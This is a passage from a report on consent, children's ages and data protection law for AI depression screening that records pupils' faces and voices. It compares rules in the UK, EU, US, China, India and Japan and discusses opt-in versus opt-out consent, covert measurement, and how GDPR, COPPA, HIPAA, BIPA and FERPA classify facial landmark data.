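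The GDPR's introductory text adds that a parent's consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. A developer could argue that its depression screening app is a preventive service. This argument is stronger if the app helps users find care, and weaker if it mainly collects recordings for the developer.

Eduverse's *Children's consent and age verification* reproduces official text from June 2026 that gives the UK age of digital consent as 13. Under the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, the government can change this to any age from 13 to 16, with Parliament's approval, and can set different ages for different services. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act adopted* (2026), ministers had to report on progress by 29 July 2026. The Data Protection Act 2018 already exempts preventive and counselling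 services from the age rule, so raising the age would not necessarily affect a screening app that counts as one.

### Schools

Schools in England and Wales must follow an unusually strict consent rule when they use biometric recognition, such as a fingerprint reader in the canteen. Under the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, a school must notify each parent of any pupil under 18 before it processes the pupil's biometric information. At least one parent must consent in writing. If the other parent objects in writing, the school can't process the information.

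If a pupil refuses to take part or otherwise objects, the school must not process the information, even if the parents have consented. The Department for Education's *Protection of biometric data of children in schools and colleges* (2026) says that the Act sets no lower age limit for this right and that a child does not have to object in writing. A six-year-old can therefore refuse by saying no. The school must then offer a reasonable alternative, such as a card or a PIN.

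A pupil can therefore refuse but can't consent alone, even at 17, which is almost the reverse of English health care. A school need not contact a particular parent if it can't find the parent, the parent lacks mental capacity, the child's welfare requires that nobody contact the parent, or contact is otherwise not reasonably practicable. If the school can't ask either parent, it needs written consent from someone else who cares for the child, or from the local authority or charity looking after the child. The Welsh Government's *Protection of biometric information in schools and colleges* states that a school can never go ahead without written consent from one of these people.

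Most AI screening probably falls outside the parental consent rule in the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*. Under the Act, information counts as biometric only if it can identify the person and the school records it intending to use it in a recognition system. The official explanatory notes, *Protection of biometric information of children in schools etc*, confirm that the consent requirement applies only to automated biometric recognition. A program that looks for signs of depression in a pupil's face does not try to identify the pupil. If the same program also logged pupils in by recognising their faces, parents would have to agree in writing to that part of the system.

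The 2012 Act requires a school to get a parent's signature before using facial recognition to identify a child at the lunch till, but not before analysing the child's face for signs of depression. General data protection law applies to the screening, as do research ethics rules if a university is involved, but neither gives every pupil the simple veto in the Act. Parliament could extend the veto by replacing the Act's test of intention with a list of uses that includes inferring a pupil's health. The Act does not cover Scotland, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Facial recognition technology in schools*.

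US rules for schools mostly let the parent decide alone. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, a federal law, requires a parent's written consent before a school can make a pupil take a survey about mental or psychological problems as part of a programme funded by the Department of Education. For many other surveys on such subjects, the school must tell parents and let them opt the child out. The law doesn't give pupils under 18 a matching right to refuse. An Illinois law introduces yearly mental health screening for public school pupils from the 2027–28 school year and lets parents opt their children out.

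COPPA also lets a company rely on a parent's consent alone for children under 13. Letting the parent decide alone makes sense for a five-year-old, who can't judge what a recording might reveal, but is harder to defend for a 12-year-old who objects to being filmed while talking about a sad memory. A pupil who vetoes the recording loses little if the school can offer a paper questionnaire or a talk with a counsellor instead. The main drawback of a veto is that the screening programme may miss unwell pupils who refuse.

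It is also unclear when a US school can consent to an app on parents' behalf. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed an exception for school consent in 2024 but left it out of the 2025 amendments because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own privacy rules. The FTC's existing guidance lets a school consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes, but it is debatable whether depression screening qualifies.

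In the EU, a state school may not be able to rely on consent at all. Privacy International's *Consent in Schools*, published in December 2026, notes that under the GDPR consent is unlikely to be freely given when a public authority has much more power than the person it asks. The school would usually need another legal basis, such as a task the law gives it, and Article 8's age limit would then not apply.

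### Ages in six jurisdictions

In China, the Personal Information Protection Law requires a parent's or guardian's consent to process the data of anyone under 14, and rules on facial recognition that took effect in June 2025 set the same age for face data. Since middle-school pupils in China are about 12 to 15, one class can include some pupils who need this consent and some who don't. The rules for medical research are stricter. Researchers need a guardian's written consent for minors generally, and should also ask the minor. Luo and colleagues describe this approach for AdoDAS.

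India sets the highest age limit. Under its Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, an organisation needs a parent's verifiable consent to process the data of anyone under 18. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025, and the consent duty is due to start in May 2027. The rules exempt health professionals, as far as necessary to protect the child's health, and schools that monitor behaviour for education or safety. A school could try to fit AI screening into that exemption, in which case it might not need a parent's consent.

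Japan's data protection law sets no general age at which a child can consent alone. Guidance from the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, puts that age between 12 and 15, depending on the data and the child. In January 2026 the commission proposed a fixed age of 16.

| Place | Age for consenting alone to data use | Below that age | Other rules that matter for screening |
|---|---|---|---|
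| US | 13, for commercial online services | Verifiable parental consent | States set the age for mental health care, such as 14 in Oregon |
| EU | 13 to 16, by country, for online services | A parent gives or authorises consent | Countries set their own ages for health care |
| UK | 13, for online services | A parent gives or authorises consent | Care at 16 in England, or younger if Gillick competent; pupil's veto on school biometric recognition in England and Wales |
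| China | 14 | Consent of a parent or guardian | Medical research needs a guardian's consent and the minor's agreement |
| India | 18, from May 2027 | Verifiable parental consent | Exemptions for health professionals and schools |
| Japan | No fixed age, about 12 to 15 in guidance | Consent of a legal representative | Regulator proposed 16 in January 2026 |

### A 15-year-old who does not want her parents told

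Suppose a 15-year-old has felt low for months. She wants to try an AI screening programme that records her face and voice, but she doesn't want her parents to find out.

If a US university runs the programme as a study, a 15-year-old girl usually cannot consent alone, because the researchers need a parent's permission. Her best chance would be a waiver of that requirement or a state policy like Oregon's. She is old enough to consent alone in Oregon, but the study must also meet all four conditions in the Oregon Public Health Division policy. A study that only collects training data fails the first condition because it offers her no direct benefit. A study that gives her a result and a route to care may pass, but the IRB must still find that asking her parents would be against her interests, extremely difficult or impossible. Fear of violence at home would probably be enough, though a wish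 for privacy may not be. Even then, the consent form would have to warn her that staff may need to notify the authorities if she reports abuse or a risk of imminent harm.

A clinic is more likely to agree to assess a girl without her parents' knowledge. In England, a clinician who finds her Gillick competent can do so, but would normally encourage her to talk to her parents and might have to share information if she were in serious danger. In Oregon, she can see a psychologist without her parents' knowledge, although the psychologist would normally involve them before treatment ended. In Idaho, the clinic would almost always need a parent's consent first. In all three places, a clinic could offer her an interview and a questionnaire without recording her, which would leave her with less to keep secret.

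An app is where a 15-year-old girl is least likely to face any check beyond a question about her age. In the United States, COPPA does not apply to her, so a company can accept her agreement without contacting anyone else. She is also old enough to agree alone in France and, under the age limit as of June 2026, in the UK. In Germany she is a year too young, unless the app counts as a preventive or counselling service. Yet the app may have no clinician to judge whether she understands the recording or to act on a worrying result.

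At school, who must consent depends partly on how the screening software works. If an English school uses face recognition to log a pupil in, it must notify her parents and get written consent from one of them. If her welfare requires that they not be contacted, another adult responsible for her must still consent in writing. If she logs in with a code instead, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 probably does not apply, and the school would have to decide under data protection law and its own safeguarding policy whether to involve her parents. In the United States, a school might need the parents' written consent or have to offer them an opt-out. Parents there could also find out about the screening later, because federal law generally gives them the right to see their child's education records until she turns 18, and those records would usually include any screening result the school keeps.

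## Whether consent is informed and free

A school can get a valid signature from the right parent without the consent being informed or free. The parent may not know what software can infer from a face, or may fear that refusing would cause trouble for the child. Even if the parent understands the screening and agrees freely, a 12-year-old may disagree with that decision at 18.

### What families want to know

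Much of the direct evidence comes from one US interview programme led from Baylor College of Medicine. Between January and August 2023, researchers interviewed 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 20 parents about computer perception tools, which use cameras, microphones, phones and wearable sensors to infer a person's mood and behaviour. In *What patients and caregivers want to know when consenting*, Sonig, Deeney and colleagues (2024) grouped the interviewees' questions into seven subjects and counted how many people raised each.

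| Subject | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tool improves care | 65% | 95% |
| How it reaches a conclusion, and how to challenge it | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy and trustworthiness | 60% | 80% |
| Data security, privacy and misuse | 60% | 75% |
| Consent and control | 35% | 75% |
| The doctor's role | 55% | 60% |
| Safety, well-being and dignity | 25% | 50% |

With 20 people in each group, one person's answer changes a figure by five percentage points, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The larger gaps suggest that parents were more concerned with whether the tool was worth using and who would control the data. Teenagers more often wanted to know how the tool had reached a conclusion about them and how to dispute one that contradicted their own experience. A consent form written for the parent who signs it could easily omit the information teenagers wanted.

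Teenagers also cared about control, despite the 35% in the table. Fourteen of the 20 were concerned about being able to turn off monitoring in private moments, compared with 11 of the parents.

*Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data* (Deeney, Sonig and colleagues, 2026) reports on what appear to be the same 40 people. Of the 20 parents, 18 were reluctant to share the data beyond the clinical team, but only nine of the adolescents were. Some teenagers were more worried about their own families seeing it. One was still trying to deal with a problem alone and did not want their parents to know about it. A parent who insists on strict confidentiality towards outsiders but expects to see every result does not protect the child's privacy within the family.

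Most participants had moderate or high trust in existing data protections, and none had low trust. But they often overestimated those protections. Several assumed that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, would cover the data, although much sensor data falls outside it. Before each interview, the researchers played a seven-minute video about the technology and paused it for questions. Understanding how the sensors worked was evidently not enough for people to know which laws applied. A parent who agrees to a school recording because they assume it is protected as medical data may be relying on a safeguard that does not exist.

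These families had already taken part in a study that recorded such data, and 23 of the 63 people the researchers contacted did not join the interviews. People who strongly object to being recorded are therefore probably missing from the sample.

Hurley, Sonig and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations for integrating multimodal computer perception and neurotechnology*, added interviews with 12 clinicians, 12 developers and two people who were both. Sixteen of the 20 adolescents and ten of the 12 clinicians raised the invasiveness of constant monitoring, but only five of the 12 developers did. This difference matters if developers write the consent form's description of the tool.

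Reinhart, Kerth and colleagues (2026) included younger children in their German study, *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*. They held 18 interviews, most of them in groups, with 58 participants aged 8 to 17, and asked about two imagined apps, one that assessed a child's development and one that monitored a chronic illness. Misuse of data and loss of privacy were major fears at every age. An older adolescent compared the app with social media, where "I know what I'm posting, I decide that". A younger one pointed out that agreeing to share a photo gallery would also share pictures of friends, who had not agreed. Another imagined that if they walked past a smoker in town, the app would detect nicotine and tell their parents, who would accuse them of smoking.

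The participants disagreed about what parents should see. One adolescent thought young people should decide for themselves from a certain age, while a child warned that an illness kept secret could get worse. All age groups agreed that a critical finding should automatically reach someone who could help. Some older adolescents also saw a case for not being told, since a person might spend years worrying about a predicted disease that never developed. A school could address much of this by asking each pupil beforehand whether they want their result, and by explaining which results staff will act on regardless.

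### Why a form cannot list every inference

A consent form can list the cameras, microphones and files in a project, but not everything that software might one day infer from the recordings. Suppose a family agrees in 2026 to a ten-minute video that researchers will analyse for signs of depression. Five years later, somebody runs the same file through a new program that is said to detect a different condition. This requires no new recording, so there is no second session at which the pupil could object.

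A developer in the study by Hurley and colleagues compared a stored voice recording to a genome sample given ten years ago, from which scientists can now learn things that nobody could have explained to the donor. A clinician made the same point using stored blood. Both comparisons suggest that researchers may know as little as families do about how the data will be used after the consent form is signed.

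The content of the recording is also hard to predict. In a chat about feelings, a pupil may start with a story about a football match and end up describing a parent's drinking. The pupil agreed to the chat before knowing what they would disclose. They can stop talking at that point, but they cannot withhold involuntary signals such as their pulse.

Even the intended inference needs explaining. A screening model usually produces a probability, and Sonig and colleagues cite research in which patients shown such figures overestimated or underestimated their risk. Counts are easier to understand than accuracy percentages. A consent form that described the best Chongqing model as "95% accurate" would match the study, but few parents would guess that about two in three of the model's flags could be wrong in an ordinary school.

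Poor explanations can also put people off needlessly. In the user study *Acceptability and Usability of a Digital Behavioral Health Platform for Youth*, most adolescents were excited about an app tracking their sleep and exercise. But many were confused about location data and did not want their therapist to follow their live location, although the app did not let therapists do this.

A team can avoid some of these problems by promising limits on how it will analyse a video, instead of trying to list everything that future software might find in it. A 13-year-old can understand a promise such as "We will analyse this video for signs of depression and anxiety, and we will ask you again before we look for anything else." But everyone who later holds a copy of the video must also keep that promise, and the team can guarantee this only if it controls who gets a copy.

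### Refusing at school

In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, for testing face recognition at an upper secondary school. The school had used cameras to record the attendance of a class of 22 pupils for three weeks. According to *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, guardians had given explicit consent and pupils could decline to take part. The school stored the data in a locked cabinet, on a computer with no internet connection.

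The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection still rejected the consent, citing a "clear imbalance" between the pupils and the organisation in charge of their data (*Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*). A school marks its pupils' work, disciplines them and writes their references. A parent may reasonably wonder whether refusing consent will affect any of this, even if the headteacher would never allow it.

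Datainspektionen, as the authority was then called, also found that the school had collected more data, and in a more intrusive way, than it needed to take attendance. Even willing consent from every family would not have solved that problem. A school that wants to record faces for depression screening would likewise have to explain why a questionnaire is not enough.

Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, England, did much less to find out what families wanted. The school, which has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, began taking lunch payments by face recognition in March 2023, according to *Essex school reprimanded after using facial recognition technology for canteen payments* (UK Information Commissioner's Office, 2024). It sent parents a letter with a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part (*Chelmer Valley High School used facial recognition tech on pupils illegally*,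 ITV, 2024). Until November 2023, the school treated every unreturned slip as consent.

In its reprimand, the ICO (2024) held that this "assumed consent" was not valid, because consent under UK data protection law requires an affirmative act. It also found that the school had not completed the required risk assessment before it started. Schools Week's *School reprimanded over illegal use of facial recognition technology* reports that the regulator thought most of the pupils were competent to consent for themselves, and objected that letting only parents opt out had denied the pupils a say.

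Both cases involved software that identifies pupils, whereas depression screening tries to infer whether they are depressed. The imbalance of power is the same, because it comes from the school and not from the software. Refusing a depression scan may be even harder than refusing the lunch camera, because the pupil might seem to be hiding depression rather than just being fussy about privacy.

Privacy International, a UK-based campaign group, argues more broadly in a December 2026 article that families can't freely refuse a school's technology because they often have no practical alternative to the school. Schooling is compulsory in most countries, so parents who keep a child at home may face prosecution. The nearest other school may charge fees, lack support for a disability, or belong to the same authority and use the same technology. Home schooling takes time, money and skill that many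 parents do not have.

The argument is most convincing when a technology covers the whole school or controls access to something pupils need. Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* gives the example of Karnataka in India, where the state plans face-scan attendance in more than 52,000 schools. The state has linked the system to the database for free midday meals, so parents who rely on those meals have little choice about the scan.

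A one-off screening session can be different, because a pupil may be able to skip it without leaving the school or losing anything. To make refusal realistic, researchers can offer all pupils a questionnaire or a talk with a counsellor, whether or not they agree to be recorded. They can also have somebody from outside the school ask for consent, collect the answers privately, and never tell teachers who refused. If the pupils who decline do another activity in the same room, their classmates may not notice that they declined.

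European data protection regulators accept this reasoning in some cases. Their joint guidance on consent gives the example of a public school asking to print pupils' photographs in a student magazine, and treats the choice as genuine if refusing has no ill effects. Screening for mental illness is a far more serious request, and the Skellefteå school had also allowed refusal. An EU school therefore can't assume that a good alternative makes consent legally valid. But the alternative still helps a pupil who wants to say no, whatever legal basis the school relies on.

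Researchers could measure how much pressure pupils feel by having the teacher ask who wants to take part in a randomly chosen half of classes, and having an outsider ask each pupil in private in the rest. If 5% refused the teacher and 20% refused the outsider, about 15 of every 100 pupils would probably have agreed to be recorded only because of who was asking.

### Opt-in and opt-out

Under opt-in (active) consent, a pupil takes part only if a parent agrees, while under opt-out (passive) consent, the pupil takes part unless a parent refuses. Villarreal, Castro-Villarreal and Peterson pooled US studies of mental health screening in schools, with 38 in the main analyses, and found that 55% of eligible pupils took part under opt-in and 90% under opt-out.

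Similar figures come from other countries. *Stakeholder Attitudes Toward the Implementation of School-Based, Universal, Mental Health Screening* covers 15 schools that worked with an Australian university. Most of them reported that about 60% of pupils returned opt-in consent.

Few of the parents who don't return consent forms seem to be firmly opposed. Forms get lost in school bags, and some parents never open the email. In a survey of 2,872 parents in eastern China (*Parental willingness and influencing factors for school-based mental health screening*), 89% were willing to have their child screened at school. But the question was about screening in general, and far fewer might be willing to have their child's face filmed.

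It is harder to say which children opt-in consent leaves out. One of the cleaner comparisons comes from Australia, though it measured weight and not mental health. *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z and the Prevalence of Overweight* (Strugnell, Orellana and colleagues, 2018) compares surveys of pupils aged about 9 to 12 in the same 26 districts of Victoria in two consecutive years. Participation rose from 36% in 2013, when consent was opt-in, to about 85% in 2014, when it was opt-out. The obesity rate was 4.5 percentage points lower in the opt-in survey, and 6.4 points lower among girls, with no clear difference among boys. The schools and the time of year also differed between the surveys, but the most likely explanation is that heavier girls, or their parents, avoided the opt-in measurements.

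Pupils who feel low might avoid a mental health screening in the same way, but the bias can also run in the opposite direction. In a 2026 trial of support for anxious children, *Parent‐led CBT delivered via online and telephone support alongside usual school practice*, the researchers expected half of the children to take part in screening, but 15% did. Half of those screened were eligible for the trial, which suggests that worried parents were more likely to come forward. Poorer families were harder to reach. A mean of 18 children were screened in schools with above-average deprivation, compared with 30 in better-off schools.

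A Dutch school project on alcohol switched from opt-out to opt-in parental consent partway through. Koning and van der Rijst (2026), in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, looked at 691 pupils aged 12 to 17 who had taken part under opt-out consent. After the switch, 352 of them (51%) remained. The project lost mostly older pupils and girls. The pupils who dropped out drank more on average, but drinking did not predict dropping out once the researchers accounted for other factors. Most of the earlier studies they cite had found that opt-in consent loses more at-risk pupils.

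This result is difficult to interpret because pupils aged 16 and over could decide for themselves, and the researchers did not separate their refusals from missing replies by parents. Some of the apparent loss of older pupils may therefore be pupils who chose to refuse.

The disagreement over opt-in and opt-out consent is partly about how to interpret a parent's silence. In an article on the University of Wisconsin–Madison website, specialists in school mental health argue that opt-in misses pupils whose parents have little contact with the school, and that opt-out gets help to more of them. Gorman (2026), writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, regards opt-in as the minimum for screening a minor. If silence is treated as agreement, the dataset will include the faces of some children whose parents would have refused had they read the letter, but leaving out families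 who are poor or have little contact with the school may produce a model that works badly for their children.

Koning and van der Rijst estimate that about 5% of parents really object, because more than 95% of pupils often take part under opt-out consent. In a school of 1,000 pupils, 5% is 50 children. The estimate is probably too low, since it counts every parent who missed the letter as having no objection.

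Opt-in is the better rule for face and voice recordings, because a pupil wrongly included in a video study has their face on file rather than just coded questionnaire answers. Researchers can recover much of the lost participation without treating silence as consent by asking every parent to tick yes or no and following up with those who don't reply. Koning and van der Rijst cite a study in which 85% of parents answered when a reply was required. Some replies will be refusals, but researchers can then tell them apart from missing replies.

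Where the law and the ethics committee allow it, a team could also use opt-out for a short questionnaire and opt-in for the recording. The questionnaire would then show who is missing from the videos. Suppose 900 pupils fill it in and 180 of them (20%) score above the cut-off. If half of those 180 agree to the recording, but 70% of the other 720 do, the team has videos of 90 high scorers and 504 low scorers. High scorers now make up only 15% of the sample. The team can correct for this by giving each pupil a weight of

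w = 1 / (share of pupils with that score who agreed)

which is 2 for a high scorer and about 1.43 for a low scorer. The weighted sample again represents 180 high scorers and 720 low scorers. The correction assumes that the pupils who agreed resemble those with similar scores who did not. That will not be exactly true, but the team would have an estimate of the bias without having filmed anyone who had not said yes.

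### After the recording

Researchers often ask for broad consent, which covers unplanned future studies of a general kind. Without it, a team would have to contact every family before each new analysis, and many useful datasets would support only one paper. Under the GDPR's introductory text, people may consent to "certain areas of scientific research" when researchers cannot fully describe the purpose in advance. US federal research rules also allow broad consent, but if someone refuses it, an ethics committee cannot later waive consent for storing that person's identifiable data or using it in further studies.

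Whether consent is too broad depends on who may use the data as well as what they may study. In interviews by Sonig and colleagues, 13 of the 20 adolescents and 16 of the 20 parents wanted only care providers and research teams to have access, not companies. One teenager would not have minded a medical study, but expected money or a discount from a company that built a product with the data. A form that asks for agreement to "research and development" covers both uses with one signature.

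Asking separate consent questions need not make families less willing to take part. *Sources of potential bias when combining routine data linkage* describes a survey of secondary pupils in which some were asked for permission to link their answers to other records. Mentioning the linkage hardly changed how many parents opted out of the survey. However, the pupils who agreed to linkage differed from the rest, so the linked data were less representative of the pupils surveyed.

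Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a parent agreed by tapping a button in the school's app, the school should not require a signed letter to withdraw. Pupils also need their own way to stop, including during the session, when a 12-year-old may find it easier to press a stop button than to interrupt an adult. Withdrawal ends future use that relies on the consent but does not make earlier use unlawful. Getting the files erased can be a separate and difficult process.

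People also can't withdraw consent they have forgotten giving. A report for the Council of Europe recommends that schools tell pupils and families about their rights every year. It also recommends that contracts bar companies from significantly changing their terms unless they inform schools, children and parents again and give them a chance to end the processing.

US researchers generally have to ask participants for their own consent when they turn 18, and participants can then overrule a decision a parent made years earlier. One parent Sonig and colleagues interviewed wanted her daughter to take control of the data as an adult. A teenager in the same study did not want the decision to be "one and done", and expected to trust different people in 20 or 30 years.

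In practice, it is hard to find everyone. Suppose a team recorded 1,000 pupils at age 12 and writes to them six years later. It reaches 600, of whom 480 agree and 120 refuse. The other 400 have moved, changed their email address or ignored the message. Keeping their videos in use treats silence as consent, as Chelmer Valley did with its slips. Removing them cuts the number of participants in the dataset by 40%. The team should choose between these outcomes before the first recording and write its choice on the form, because once the replies come in it will have a strong interest in keeping the data. It should also ask for a personal contact address, since a school email account usually closes when the pupil leaves.

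Eighteen is also rather late to ask again. A team that asks at 15 or 16 would learn of most changes of mind sooner, while the school can still find the pupil.

Asking participants for consent again can conflict with protecting their identities. To contact them, the team must keep the key that links their codes to their names, and somebody could steal it. If the team destroys the key, it can no longer contact them. That may still be the better protection for derived features that reveal very little. For raw video, destroying the key prevents participants from being asked again and adds little anonymity, because their faces are still recognisable.

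Deeney and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which participants can review and change their choices over time, usually through a website or an app. A teenager could allow a university to use the voice recording, refuse a company, and change both answers at 18. Dynamic consent suits people whose views are still forming, but the team has to maintain accounts and identities for years, and participants benefit only if they keep logging in.

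### Measuring pupils without telling them

Developers often cite as an advantage that a camera can collect data from pupils without interrupting them. The measurement is unobtrusive if the pupil knows about it but does not have to do anything, and covert if the pupil does not know. For example, if a robot that plays a game with a pupil says at the start that it will film their face and estimate their pulse, the measurement is unobtrusive. If it mentions only the game, the pulse measurement is covert.

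A developer interviewed by Hurley and colleagues described someone estimating a person's heart rate from blood flow in a video of the face, guessing what the person is feeling, and acting on the guess without the person knowing. The developer objected that this leaves the person out of the conversation, when a fast pulse could have many causes. A pupil who has just run up the stairs could quickly correct the mistake if anyone asked.

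Covert measurement meets none of the conditions for good consent. A pupil who does not know that a system is estimating their pulse cannot refuse and will not think to withdraw. An opt-out letter does not help if it omits the measurement, and the pupil cannot reconsider at 18 unless someone tells them about it. According to Privacy International, investigators had to search procurement records to learn that schools in Serbia had cameras capable of face recognition.

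The scientific argument for telling pupils less is that people behave differently when they know someone is watching. One teenager told Hurley and colleagues that monitoring might make her act a certain way for the devices, and a parent doubted that a child who knew about the monitoring would give honest data. If pupils learn that lowered brows count as a sign of depression, some will avoid lowering them.

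However, researchers can protect the measurement without hiding it, by telling pupils that software will analyse their face, voice and pulse for signs of low mood and keeping back only which expressions matter. If a study needs to hide more, they can ask pupils and parents beforehand to agree that the team will withhold some details, then explain everything straight after the session and offer to delete the recording. That may be acceptable for a low-risk experiment on attention, but it is much harder to defend when the hidden part is a mental health assessment that could reach a parent or teacher.

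Parents can also make a measurement covert. One mother in the study by Sonig and colleagues said she would not lie to her daughter, but probably would not tell her everything a device was tracking, because it might make her anxious at bedtime. Her motive was kind and her worry may well have been justified, but her daughter could not have assented to tracking she did not know about. In *She's a child, my decision*, a small interview study in north-east England, parents frequently agreed to a school's use of their children's information without asking the children, even when the children were able to have a view. Researchers who need assent should therefore explain the recording to the pupil directly, rather than rely on the parent to do so.

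A recording made openly can also become covert years later. If one team films pupils with their full knowledge to study facial expressions, and another team then measures their pulse from the same files, the pupils are in the same position as if someone had hidden a sensor in the room. The second team may never have met the pupils and may believe that the original consent form covers its work.

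## How the law classifies and restricts the data

A research team that wants to measure pulses in another team's videos needs the families' consent and must also follow the laws on using such files. What those laws require depends on how they classify the data. An engineer would call any table of facial measurements biometric data, but the legal classification depends on who holds the table and what they do with it.

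A file from a school screening session might describe a 12-year-old girl under the code P0417. Each row gives the positions of her facial landmarks in one frame of video, and a final column gives the model's depression score. The file contains no name, picture or sound, and the research team keeps the key that links the code to the girl.

### Biometric and health data under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified directly or indirectly. The file is personal data for the team because the team has the key.

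Article 9 bans the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, health care by a professional bound to secrecy, or research under a law that provides safeguards. Biometric data and health data both belong to these categories, but they qualify under different conditions.

Article 4 defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 is narrower, because it protects biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone. A school that matches a girl's face to a register at the lunch till has to comply with Article 9, but a team that uses her facial landmarks only to count how often she frowns probably does not, at least for the landmarks.

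No such condition applies to health data, which are personal data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. Under the GDPR's introductory text, their source does not matter, so a depression score from a school robot counts as health data, just as a psychiatrist's note does.

An incorrect screening score still counts as special-category data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on using such data applies whether or not the information is correct. In 2024, it held that an online order for a non-prescription medicine can be health data even if it is only probable that the medicine is for the customer. A developer therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that the model produces only a probability.

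The classification is less clear if the team deletes the score column. The landmarks alone don't describe the girl's health, but the team collected them to look for depression and could recompute the score in minutes. A cautious team would keep treating them as health data. If a parent had filmed the same face in a school play and nobody had analysed the footage for health information, the landmarks would probably be ordinary personal data.

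### Who holds the file in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Separate laws apply to children's apps, health care and schools, and each has its own definitions.

COPPA, the law on children's online data, comes closest to protecting the landmarks themselves. Since the 2025 amendments, its definition of personal information has included biometric identifiers that "can be used" for automated or semi-automated recognition of a person, such as voiceprints or facial templates. Some companies wanted the rule to cover only identifiers that an operator uses for recognition, which would have been closer to the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission refused, partly because operators might then collect sensitive data and keep them for later use.

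The FTC had also proposed to cover all "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". That wording would have settled the question for P0417. Many commenters objected that it was too broad or vague, and the FTC dropped it because it might include data that "cannot currently be used to identify and contact a specific individual". The FTC still intends the rule to cover a photograph converted into numbers if those numbers can identify the child.

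COPPA therefore covers the landmarks as a biometric identifier only if software can recognise the girl from them. As software improves, an unchanged file that falls outside the definition in 2026 could fall within it in 2030. The depression score is easier to classify because it counts as personal information once the company combines it with something that identifies her, such as her account. The FTC also declined to exempt biometric data that a company deletes promptly.

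HIPAA, the main health privacy law, covers health insurers, most health care providers and the contractors who handle data for them. A clinic that made the file would normally have to comply, but a school, a university psychology department or an app company normally would not, even with an identical file.

A clinic can share data without HIPAA's restrictions once it has de-identified them. Under the Safe Harbor method, it must remove 18 types of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. These identifiers include names, most places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year. They also include "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints" and full-face photographs "and any comparable images".

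The clinic would have to remove the girl's video, but could leave in her age, sex and depression score. It could also keep the code P0417, provided it did not derive the code from information about her and does not share the key. It is less clear whether the clinic would have to remove the facial landmarks. HIPAA does not define a biometric identifier, and a table of coordinates is not an image, although a short program could draw the outline of a face from it. The last item on HIPAA's list of identifiers, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", might cover a detailed landmark track.

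A clinic that wants to keep the landmarks would do better to use HIPAA's other method, in which an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. Safe Harbor costs little and is easy to check, but the US health department wrote its list of identifiers in 2000, when few people had reason to think about landmark tracks.

### A thumbprint in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fewer kinds of data but lets people sue. Before a private company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a "scan of hand or face geometry", it must give written notice and get a written release, which a minor's legal representative can sign.

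In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach went on a school trip to a Six Flags amusement park near Chicago. His mother had bought him a season pass online, and staff scanned his thumb when he collected it. She learned about the scan when he came home and she asked for the paperwork. According to her complaint, the company had not explained in writing what it would do with the print, and neither she nor her son had signed a release.

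In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a boy could sue Six Flags for violating his rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, even if he had suffered no other injury. The court noted that people cannot change their biometric identifiers if someone misuses them, so making them wait for further harm before suing would defeat the Act's purpose.

The ruling matters for minors because a leaked face scan may do no visible harm for years. The Act provides damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A company that negligently scanned 3,783 pupils without releases, the number the Shenzhen robot screened, could owe about $3.8 million. People in the EU can also claim compensation, including for distress, but the Court of Justice held in 2023 that the GDPR breach must have caused them damage.

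The landmarks in P0417 describe the geometry of a face, and the Act's definition does not require the company to use them for identification. However, in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that such data must at least be capable of identifying someone. As with COPPA, a claim over the landmarks would depend on technical evidence. The Act does not cover the depression score.

The Act also exempts many of the organisations likely to screen adolescents. It does not apply to public schools or to information that a provider captures from a patient in a health care setting. Federal judges have exempted universities, reasoning that their student lending makes them financial institutions.

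### US school privacy law and its gaps

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to schools that receive federal education funds, which include nearly all public schools. It protects education records, which are records directly related to a student and maintained by the school or someone acting for it. If the school keeps the file on P0417, the landmarks and the score are part of an education record. The school generally needs a parent's written consent to disclose either in identifiable form.

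FERPA's test for identifiable data suits a school better than a fixed list of identifiers. It covers details that would let a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, identify the student with reasonable certainty. Removing the name may therefore not be enough if the file describes the only 15-year-old boy in a class.

FERPA lets a school share records with a contractor without asking parents, if the contractor does work that staff would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the contractor uses the records. A school could give a screening company access in this way. The US Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that parents cannot sue over a violation. The Department of Education can cut off a school's funding, but that would hurt the pupils, so it is not a very credible threat.

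The largest gap concerns research, where a face video with a depression score can have less legal protection than a pupil's maths grade. If a university team records pupils for its own study and shares nothing with the school, the files are probably not education records. HIPAA usually does not apply because the team provides no care, and COPPA generally excludes nonprofits. The remaining protections are research ethics rules, the university's promises to the families and any applicable state law.

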